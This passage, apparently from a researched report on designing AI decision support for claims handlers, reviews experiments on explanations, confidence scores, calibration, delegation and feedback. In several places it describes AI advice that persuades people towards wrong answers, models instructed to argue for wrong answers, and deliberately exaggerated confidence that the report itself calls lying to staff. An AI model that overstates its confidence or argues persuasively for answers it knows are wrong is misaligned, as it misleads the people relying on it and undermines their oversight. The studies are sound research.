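All three groups used the extra score and became much more accurate. But the groups that saw reasoning stayed closer to the AI, even though they knew it lacked this score, the most important fact, and their accuracy improved less. The difference in improvement was statistically significant for both brief (p = 0.042) and extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). Cutting the reasoning from three paragraphs to one made little difference, so shortening an explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem.

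Showing the reasoning helped slightly while people and the AI had the same information. The AI was the better judge at that stage, and people who agreed with it more became modestly more accurate. The bottom row of the table measures improvement from the first 20 candidates to the last 20, and the groups that saw reasoning improved less partly because they started from a slightly higher level. Their loss of accuracy on the last 20 candidates was therefore probably smaller than the 2 or 3 point difference in that row.

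The displayed text was also tidier than a model's raw reasoning, which often includes doubts and changes of direction. The researchers had a model rewrite the original as three reasons supporting its decision, and the brief version had to end in a clear verdict. Participants in effect read one side of an argument. The result is relevant to the many products that also show edited summaries, but reasoning that displayed the AI's doubts might have persuaded people less.

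Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their task was much simpler than real hiring. Experts might resist the AI because they trust their own knowledge more, or they might be more easily swayed by reasoning in the jargon of their field. Participants also could not reply to the AI. The researchers suggest testing systems that let users interrupt with facts they know, or that ask for those facts before making a recommendation. A claims screen could include the question, "Do you know anything about this claim that is not in the file?" A handler who knows that the claimant's street flooded last week would then have a reason to remember it before the AI argues for rejection. That might work better than asking her to commit to an answer first, which participants in this experiment had already done.

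Still, the timing of the AI's suggestion matters. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News report on the study, suggests having users form a hypothesis first and then use the AI to point out other possibilities. This is a sensible precaution, but students in the drug experiment and participants in the hiring experiment all committed to an answer first, and explanations still swayed them.

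### Showing explanations only above a threshold

If explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, it seems natural to show them only when the AI is probably right. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining only the cases where the AI's confidence exceeds 85% would improve accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for explaining every case.

That comparison is weak. The researchers calculated the threshold's effect from the existing data and did not test it on a separate group. The 4.4 points also appear to be the average gain on the explained cases alone, which made up 52% of the total. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about 2.3 points, so explaining every case would have been better. The same problem affects their proposal to show explanations only to the less competent half of the students, whose reported benefit of 4.7 points comes to about 2.4 across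 all students.

The threshold could hardly have worked anyway, because the AI's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above the threshold and in 73.4% of all cases. In the other version of the paper, however, 45% of cases were above the threshold and the AI was right in 91% of them. The two versions differ too much for policy to be based on this estimate.

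A designer can work out a better threshold from a trial. Let *g* be the number of points by which an explanation raises accuracy when the AI is right, *l* the number by which it lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong, and *p* the probability that the AI is right in a given case. Then:

*show the explanation if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l, which means if p is greater than l ÷ (g + l)*

With the medical students' figures, the threshold is 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9), or 44%. In the study of moles, adding the written explanation to the prediction gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong, so the threshold is 58%. If these effects are similar at every confidence level, which neither study establishes, a threshold of 85% would withhold many explanations that do more good than harm.

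Persuasive explanations are less useful once the office lets the AI settle the cases on which it is confident, as the delegation experiments support. In the earlier example, this leaves the handler with 200 unclear claims, on which she is right 85% of the time and the AI at most 67%. The AI has already settled most of the cases in which a persuasive explanation would have helped her. On the remaining claims, an argument for the AI's answer can only pull her towards the less accurate judge. The screen should therefore help her examine the evidence on these claims without arguing for the AI's conclusion.

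### Evidence that explanations can help

The best recent evidence for displaying reasoning comes from a study of experienced doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

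Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (p = 0.040). When the AI's diagnosis and argument were both wrong, they followed it 30.4% of the time, almost the same as those who saw a diagnosis with a similarly faulty but brief explanation (30.6%). Unlike the medical students and laypeople, the radiologists showed no sign of being more easily misled by a fuller explanation.

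But the step-by-step group also received better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate, so that group saw 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, while the group with little explanation saw 15. The extra correct diagnosis alone could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step argument still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In cases where the AI was equally correct in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the argument and 89.6% with little explanation, but the difference was not significant. This second comparison is cleaner, but it excludes many of the cases in which an explanation could have mattered. An effect of a few points is plausible, but 7.2 points is probably an overestimate.

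Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong. The researchers think a list of named options creates an illusion of completeness and discourages people from considering anything else. If so, adding alternatives to a claims screen may not be a safe way to encourage doubt.

A second study of doctors suggests the opposite. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on identifying skin diseases from photographs. All versions of the AI helped them, but the prediction alone helped most. According to Zewe, written explanations improved their accuracy least, and wrong advice did not mislead them as it did laypeople. Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

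The physicians may have been resilient to bad explanations partly because they had few correct answers to abandon. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, while laypeople, who had an easier task with two options, were right nearly 70% of the time. The two studies suggest that expertise gives some protection against bad explanations, but their results differ on whether experts benefit from good ones.

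Each of these explanations concerns a single case. An explanation can also describe the AI's overall logic, such as which facts it generally weighs most heavily, and people can read it before they delegate. Von Zahn and colleagues, in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025), found that such explanations improved people's judgment of their own ability, and with it their decisions about what to delegate. The benefit arose mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own.

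This finding matters because poor metaknowledge was the main obstacle in the delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues. Suppose a handler judges leaks mostly by the age of the pipes and learns that the AI gives most weight to the delay between the damage and the report. The contrast may make her wonder how good her own rule is and for which claims it fails. If she learns that the AI uses the same rule, she has no new reason to doubt herself. She may also defer to the AI's rule even if it is worse than hers, so an office should check that the AI's general rules are sound before presenting them as a standard of comparison.

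### Making it cheaper to check the answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people decide whether to check a recommendation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. This account fits many of these results. Someone may accept a wrong answer because she saw that checking it would take as much work as doing the task herself, rather than because the explanation won her over.

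They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. The form of an explanation matters because it affects how hard the AI's answer is to check. If the AI only names an exit, a person has to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI also draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. The line saves her almost no work on a very easy maze, but it may save her most of the work on a difficult one.

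*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations are useful for decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Even an accurate account of how the AI reached its answer does not help if the person cannot use it to check that answer. The paper also argues that most decision tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. For example, nobody can confirm from a résumé that a candidate will succeed, or from a loan application that the borrower will repay.

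Their claim is probably too strong as a description of everything explanations do. The overall explanations tested by Von Zahn and colleagues helped people judge themselves, which isn't the same as checking an answer. For explanations of single cases, though, it gives designers a good question to ask: could the handler tell from this that the AI was wrong, and how long would it take her? These are four explanations that might accompany a recommendation to reject a water damage claim:

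| Explanation | How the handler could check it |
|---|---|
| "The plumber's invoice is dated two days before the reported leak" | Compare two dates |
| "Clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks, and the plumber found long-term corrosion" | Open the clause and the report at the marked lines |
| "The damage is typical of a long-standing leak" | Order an inspection |
| "The photographs contributed 62% of the score" | She can't |

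The first two explanations point to evidence outside the AI. The third is another opinion from the same AI, and the fourth describes the AI's calculation without giving her anything to compare it with. The fourth may be the most faithful account of what the model did and still be the least useful on this screen, though it could be useful in a technical audit.

Even an explanation that is easy to check can mislead. A handler can confirm that clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks and fail to notice that clause 9 makes an exception for concealed pipes. A true and relevant fact may support a wrong conclusion, as it did with the misshapen mole. An explanation that points to one piece of evidence may also distract the handler from the rest. If the office knows which other facts commonly reverse a decision, the screen can list them next to the explanation for the handler to rule out.

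### When an explanation should help

An explanation helps people spot errors if it looks different when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of water damage claims, and the handler finds its explanations convincing 80% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. A convincing explanation then gives her no information about whether the AI is right. She should still put the chance at 70%, even if reading the explanation made her more confident.

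Now suppose that, with marked evidence to check, she finds the explanation convincing on 90% of the claims the AI gets right and only 30% of those it gets wrong. For a convincing explanation, the chance that the AI is right is now:

*(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 87.5%*

For an unconvincing one, it falls to 25%, so she has a reason to accept the first recommendation and overrule the second. Before any full trial, an office can estimate these percentages cheaply by asking a few handlers to rate explanations of past claims without telling them which recommendations were wrong.

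Three further conditions follow from the experiments. The person must have the expertise or evidence to test the explanation's claims, as the radiologists did and the people judging moles did not. Checking must take her clearly less effort than deciding the case from scratch, or she will skip it or gain nothing from it. And if she knows things that the AI doesn't, the screen should prompt her to use them before it presents any argument. Where these conditions fail, showing only the recommendation is the safer default for a person who is often better than the AI. If the AI is clearly better than she is and the law still requires her to decide, a persuasive explanation may be worth having, provided the office acknowledges that the explanation's purpose is to increase agreement.

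If the office owes the claimant reasons that do not help the handler decide, it can put them in the file or the decision letter without showing them to the handler before she decides.

### How to notice that an explanation only persuades

The most informative test compares how much an explanation changes the acceptance of right recommendations with how much it changes the acceptance of wrong ones. In an invented trial, the AI makes 200 recommendations on water damage claims, 140 right and 60 wrong, and the handler must accept or overrule each one.

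| | No explanation | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 140 | 126 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 60 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 171 | 175 | 184 |

Explanation X raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by five percentage points. It produces four more correct decisions than no explanation, so a designer who saw only the bottom row would probably keep it. Explanation Y raises acceptance of right recommendations by the same amount but reduces acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should do.

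The benefit of X also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose, as before, that half of the claims are burst pipes, on which the AI is right 90% of the time, and half are slow leaks, on which it is right 50% of the time. If X has the same effect on both types, it gains 4.5 correct decisions and loses 0.5 on burst pipes, but gains and loses 2.5 on slow leaks. If a wet winter brought mostly slow leaks, the improvement would shrink even though neither the AI nor the explanation had changed.

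A good AI makes few wrong recommendations, so an ordinary trial may contain too few to measure the second row. The office can include more of the AI's past mistakes in a test session if it tells handlers the mix is not typical and calculates the overall effect using the real proportions. It can also have the AI write arguments for answers known to be wrong. If handlers find these as convincing as the genuine explanations, the quality of the argument is not helping them detect errors. This test must not use live claims, because a successful argument would deny somebody a valid payment.

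The office can also log whether handlers open the invoice or clause that an explanation cites. If they accept more recommendations but open less of the evidence, the explanation has replaced checking instead of making it easier. As in the hiring experiment, the office can give handlers a relevant fact that the AI lacks on some test claims, then compare how much the fact improves their decisions with and without the explanation. This test is especially useful when a person is kept involved mainly because she knows things the AI doesn't.

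## Deciding whether to show the AI's confidence

A confidence score can help the handler spot the AI's least reliable water damage recommendations. In the income experiment in *Beyond Predictions*, the group that saw a confidence score made the most correct decisions. Software can also use the score to assign claims without showing it to anyone, so designers can decide separately whether to show it to a person weighing a recommendation.

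### What calibration does and doesn't guarantee

Suppose the office looks up the AI's stated confidence on last month's 1,000 claims and checks how often the AI was right:

| Stated confidence | Claims | AI right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| 90% | 200 | 166 | 83% |
| 70% | 100 | 69 | 69% |

The AI is overconfident, mostly at the upper levels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, use to measure people's confidence:

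*expected calibration error = the sum, over all confidence levels, of share of cases × gap between confidence and accuracy*

Here it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.3 percentage points. The office can correct this by relabelling the scores, showing 95% wherever the model's score is 99%, and doing the same for the other scores. The error on these claims is then zero, and it should stay small as long as new claims resemble the old ones.

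However, an AI that gave 90% as its confidence on every claim would also have an error of zero, because it was right on 900 of the 1,000. A useful score must also be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Even that may not be enough. Suppose the handler had decided the same claims alone, and the office compared her answers with the AI's:

| Corrected confidence | Handler's accuracy alone | Disagreements | AI right in disagreements |
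|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| 83% | 75% | 48 | 32 (67%) |
| 69% | 55% | 42 | 28 (67%) |

The AI's confidence score is perfectly calibrated, but when the AI and the handler disagree, the AI is right two times out of three whatever its score. Claims that are hard for the AI are also hard for the handler, so the score measures how hard a claim is without indicating which of them is right. If she sees "95%" beside a recommendation she disagrees with, she may think the AI is almost certainly right, when the chance is 67%. Her best policy is to accept the AI's answer in all 150 disagreements, which she can do without seeing a score.

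When a question has only two possible answers and all errors are equally bad, using the AI's confidence score to settle its disagreements with the user can beat always siding with the AI or always with the user only if, among these disagreements, the AI is right more than half the time at some confidence levels and less than half the time at others. If the AI's accuracy varies with its confidence but doesn't cross the halfway mark, the score could still help the user choose which disagreements to investigate.

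### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

Few experiments have studied the same people both delegating to an AI and weighing its advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did so with 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind today's best. Each team picked two agents at a time and at first knew them only by nicknames. The figures here come from the preprint, and the error rates in the conference version are slightly lower, such as 3.7% instead of 3.9% for under-reliance.

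In the delegation decision, which came first, a moderator read out a question whose clues went from hard to easy, and any person or AI agent could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Nobody could check an agent's answer before it interrupted, but a team could mute its agent for the rest of the game. One team asked to mute its agent after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was "Christ".

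Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the agent, achieving 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But their timing was poor, with only 9% of mutes coming at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of about 10 questions out of 20. (The preprint also puts the average mute 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible given these figures.) The gains are rough estimates because nobody knows whether a teammate would have answered correctly if the agent hadn't interrupted with a wrong answer.

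A team that answered correctly earned a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. This gain from working together is impressive, although the question writers had made it easier to achieve by targeting different weaknesses in people and AI.

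The teams made few reliance errors. When they were wrong and an agent had the right answer, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When they were right, they switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time.

One of the researchers used video recordings to code how teams chose their revised answers. The next table leaves out cases where the team followed two agreeing agents and cases where nobody had offered a right answer. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

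| What the team went by | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 90.9% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An agent's confidence | 11 | 54.5% |
| Nothing clear | 22 | 50.0% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence was near chance at settling disagreements. But 6 right answers out of 11 (54.5%, although their main text gives 52.3%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%, so the tournament is weak evidence that confidence scores are useless. It does illustrate why they can be hard to use. On one question, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. The agents' builders had used different methods to produce the scores, so the agent with the higher score was not necessarily more likely to be right.

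Agreement affected the teams more than confidence did. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other agent had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in all other cases. The first figure comes from only 31 cases, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. In a claims office, a second AI could therefore do harm if it tends to make the same mistakes as the handler.

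Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players also favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, although these features were only weak signs that an answer was right. Among the strongest predictors, only grounding in evidence was linked to both correct answers and players' choices.

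Gor and colleagues draw five design principles from these results:

| Principle | A version for the claims office |
|---|---|
| Give users granular control over the AI's involvement | Let the handler switch the AI off for slow leaks alone |
| Standardise confidence across models | Make "90%" mean the same for every AI on the screen |
| Show evidence from the collaboration as it accumulates | "Right on 18 of your last 20 burst pipes" |
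| Design for mutual coverage, targeting under-reliance | Highlight confident recommendations on claims where the handler often errs |
| Anchor explanations in evidence | Cite the plumber's invoice |

The researchers observed players but tested none of these changes, so the principles are hypotheses for an office to try. The fourth is the riskiest. It assumes that the AI's confidence is still reliable when the AI and the person disagree, and it would worsen over-reliance in an office where that is the main problem.

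### Percentages, frequencies and words

Even a good confidence score doesn't help if people misread it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and found that they read a confidence percentage in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A handler who reads a score that way will check the AI's most confident answers least, including the wrong ones.

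The researchers then randomly assigned 5,151 people to see confidence as a label, a percentage or a bubble, to see information about sources, or to see no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people found an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Because the experiment measured impressions, it does not show whether any format improves decisions.

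Stating the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as "of 100 past claims with this score, the AI was right on 83", rules out most of these misreadings. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites a skin cancer screening study in which a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and reduced confirmation bias. People's age and familiarity with statistics also affected the results.

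Better formats and more numerate staff may not be enough, however. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, found that displaying uncertainty alone improved neither team performance nor people's understanding of the AI, compared with showing only its recommendations. Adding guidance about what people and the AI are each good at made participants significantly better at relying on themselves when they were right, and somewhat improved team performance. The difficulty and type of case seemed to explain performance, but numeracy and familiarity with the format did not. Similarly, in the delegation experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, facts about the AI helped most alongside facts about the task.

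Language models can also express confidence in words, which people interpret differently. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of people's estimates for "likely" in a 1982 study ran from 55% to 85%. If a screen uses such words, it should define them. Leaving them to the model's writing style can also affect how much people rely on it. In experiments cited in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), people relied on an AI more or less depending on how confident it appeared.

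A deeper problem is that a language model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to give an answer more than the answer's accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models.

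Kumaran used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5. When the models chose from a scale of verbal labels, their confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. A score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer option reached 0.62 to 0.80. Relabelling cannot close this gap, because it changes the numbers without changing their order. One model gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

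None of these models is among today's strongest. The computed score is easy to obtain only when the model picks from a fixed list of answers, and many commercial products don't reveal the probabilities. A buyer should still ask the vendor whether a displayed "90%" is a computed probability or text the model generated when prompted for its confidence.

### Effects on the handler's own confidence

The AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li and colleagues had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they stated their own answer and confidence for each case before seeing the AI's. The AI's average confidence was 80.4%, close to its accuracy of 80%, while people working alone were right about 64% of the time.

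In the second round, people's average confidence moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third, when the AI was no longer there. This happened even to people who only watched the AI decide. Feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect.

The shift was in the wrong direction for 201 of the 270 people, because they were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, with a correlation of 0.17, but the correlation was close to zero in later rounds. Among people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision, those with worse calibration also tended to reject more of its correct answers. Showing a handler that the AI is confident could therefore make the handler less willing to accept its advice.

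The experiment had no group that worked with the AI without seeing its confidence, so it can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of practice or of working with an AI at all. Even so, the result should concern any office that relies on handlers to know their own limits. Pointing out the problem may not help. In Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* (2025), 90.6% of the people in a first study were overconfident. In a second study, telling people whether they were overconfident did not improve their later unaided decisions. AI advice raised accuracy, but largely because people aligned their answers and confidence with the AI's instead of examining its advice.

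### Overstating confidence on purpose

If people give an accurate AI too little weight, an office might improve decisions by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) on four tasks, including identifying the period of a painting and spotting sarcasm. People answered, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

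The researchers first modelled how people respond to advice, and found that they changed their answers at all only about half the time. They then searched for the distortion that would make final answers most accurate, using the formula

*displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α × L + β))*

where *L* is the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, according to its original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%.

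In a randomised test with 50 Americans per task, exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a second test in Britain with two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggerated advice than with the original. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. The advice was better than the average participant on every task, so almost anything that increased agreement with it would have helped. The researchers had also told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, when it was about 90% accurate for paintings, so some of the benefit may have come from offsetting that understatement.

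The obvious objection is that the office would be lying to its staff. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. A handler who must answer for a decision needs true information about the advice behind it, and so does an auditor who later asks why she followed the advice.

Honesty also has practical advantages. The experiment gave participants no feedback on individual answers and did not follow them over time, but a handler would eventually notice that recommendations marked "95%" often fail. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed regarded confident errors as a serious breach of trust, and one said he would probably stop using AI. Vendors already have a reason to exaggerate, because people in research cited by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they couldn't easily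 check the advisers' accuracy.

Openly asking the handler to defer to the AI can produce more correct decisions than showing her an exaggerated confidence score. In the 150 disagreements in the earlier example, suppose she accepts the AI's answer half the time, at random. She gets 75 right. If an exaggerated score raises that share to 80%, she gets 90 right. If the office instead tells her truthfully that the AI is right in two out of three disagreements, and asks her to accept its answer unless she has evidence from outside the file, she can get at least 100 right, provided she overrules it only when that evidence is good.

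### Tests to run before showing a score

The office can do most of the checking with past claims, before any handler sees a score.

1. Compare stated confidence with observed accuracy, separately for each type of claim. Small groups give only rough answers: with 100 claims and an observed accuracy of 69%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model.

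2. Have handlers decide a sample of claims alone, then work out how often the AI is right in disagreements at each confidence level. This takes more data than the first test, because 48 disagreements leave a margin of about 13 points. If the AI's accuracy hardly varies with its confidence, replace the score with a general instruction.

3. Ask handlers how many of 100 claims marked "83% sure" they would expect the AI to get right, and whether the mark means that someone has checked the claim. If their answers vary widely, change the wording before testing anything else.

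4. Run a randomised trial in which one group sees the real scores and another sees only the AI's average accuracy, in the same place and format. If both groups do equally well, the case-by-case score adds nothing. As with explanations, count accepted right and wrong recommendations separately.

5. During the trial, ask handlers how sure they are before they see the AI's answer, and include some claims without AI at the end. If their confidence has risen but their accuracy hasn't, the score is damaging their judgment of when to rely on themselves, even if the team's results have improved.

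## Using feedback and training to teach people when to delegate

A handler who never finds out which decisions were right cannot learn whether a confidence score or an explanation deserves her attention. Most participants in the published experiments were in this position. Berger and colleagues (latest version August 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after deciding a case). Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback.

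### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues compared average synergy in conditions with and without feedback. The intervals are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
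| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people saw explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94), but feedback made no detectable difference when they saw no explanations.

Of the 172 effect sizes that involved explanations, 148 came from people who never learned whether the AI had been right. The disappointing average for explanations therefore mostly describes people who could not check them against results, which limits the case against transparency. With feedback, a handler might notice that the AI's rejections are often wrong when it mentions the age of a stain, and start to discount those remarks.

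This comparison is only correlational, however, because none of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The 24 effect sizes in the bottom row come from just four papers, which differed from the rest in other ways. In one of them, the experiment by Bansal et al., the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which makes synergy easier to achieve regardless of feedback. Explanations added nothing in that experiment, even though people received feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the characteristics from the original meta-analysis, and the effects kept the same direction. Those checks make a single obvious confounder less likely, but they don't replace an experiment that randomly assigns feedback.

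The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did vary feedback. People answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. With feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and that of a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to tell the two apart.

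Even with feedback, people learned imperfectly. In the first experiment, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on the last question, which was one they had been unsure about.

A good track record increased the influence of one-line hints about as much as that of full conversations, so people may simply have learned that this adviser was usually right, without getting better at judging its arguments. A handler who has to delegate needs to know *which* claims the AI gets right. When Fügener and colleagues gave people feedback on every image, accuracy barely improved. Feedback seems to teach people how good an AI is overall more readily than what it is good at, perhaps because a single session contains too few cases of each kind.

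### How people learn from each outcome

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the study in which people carried their impressions of an AI from one task to the next, tracked this learning case by case. The simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. Each participant did ten cases of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. For each case, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Afterwards they estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time and rated their confidence in themselves.

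*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people's ratings of their belief in the AI and of their own self-confidence both predicted whether they delegated next. A 10-point higher belief in the AI was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and 10-point higher self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. The two estimates are close and each has a sizeable margin of error, although the researchers call belief in the AI the dominant driver. Training that covers only the AI would leave out self-confidence, which matters nearly as much.

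The AI's actual accuracy on one task had no further influence on what people expected from it on the next, once their impression from the earlier task was accounted for. Expectations also varied before the AI had done anything, with each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation going with an initial estimate about 8 points higher.

The study's best-known result, that people revise their beliefs at half the ideal rate, needs a correction. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while the rest changed by about 95% of the ideal amount. The 95% figure overstates how well people learn, because it excludes every case in which they failed to react, but it does show that people do not all learn at half speed.

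The ideal rate comes from a simple formula. Suppose a person starts with an estimate *p* and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen *S* cases. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones:

*new estimate = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)*

If she starts at 70%, held as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases, one right answer should raise her estimate to 73% and one wrong answer should lower it to 64%. Someone who thinks in round tens would stay at 70% after the success and drop to 60% after the failure. So an unchanged estimate may reflect rounding rather than a refusal to learn, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that estimates were more likely to change after a more surprising result.

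The formula also shows that people can learn only a little from ten cases. If an ideal learner first estimates the AI's accuracy on grammar questions at 70%, and the AI then gets three of ten right, the learner's estimate falls only to 50%, still far above the true 30%. An office that already knows the AI's accuracy from thousands of claims should tell its handlers that figure and use practice to teach what a figure can't convey.

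### Teaching people where the AI is weak

Training can cover what a hard case looks like. In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) tested a short lesson with 111 people, about half of whom received it. The lesson described what people and AI are each good and bad at when classifying images, including people's overconfidence and the AI's dependence on the categories it has learned. Those who read it then summarised it in two sentences. Everyone went on to classify eight images and could delegate each one to an AI. The researchers had picked difficult images, and people's own answers were right only 28% of the time.

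The lesson raised the share of images that people delegated from 48% to 62%, and people who delegated more got more images right. Pinski and colleagues conclude that the lesson made people's decisions to delegate more consistent with their own judgment of whether an image suited a person or the AI.

The published numbers do not support that conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024), which gives the full account, reports that the link between people's judgment and their delegation was almost the same with the lesson as without it. The coefficients were −0.099 and −0.082 for how well an image suited people, and 0.101 and 0.085 for how well it suited the AI. These differences are much smaller than their standard errors. The lesson did not change people's judgments either. Both groups rated the images' suitability for people above 5 out of 7, although people got most of the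 images wrong.

The lesson demonstrably made people delegate more, but it was tested on images where delegating more was nearly always right. Simply telling people to delegate more might have worked equally well. The test would have needed some images on which people were better than the AI to show whether they had learned when to delegate. The lesson also reduced people's intention to keep using AI, so an office that judged the training by their enthusiasm would have dropped it.

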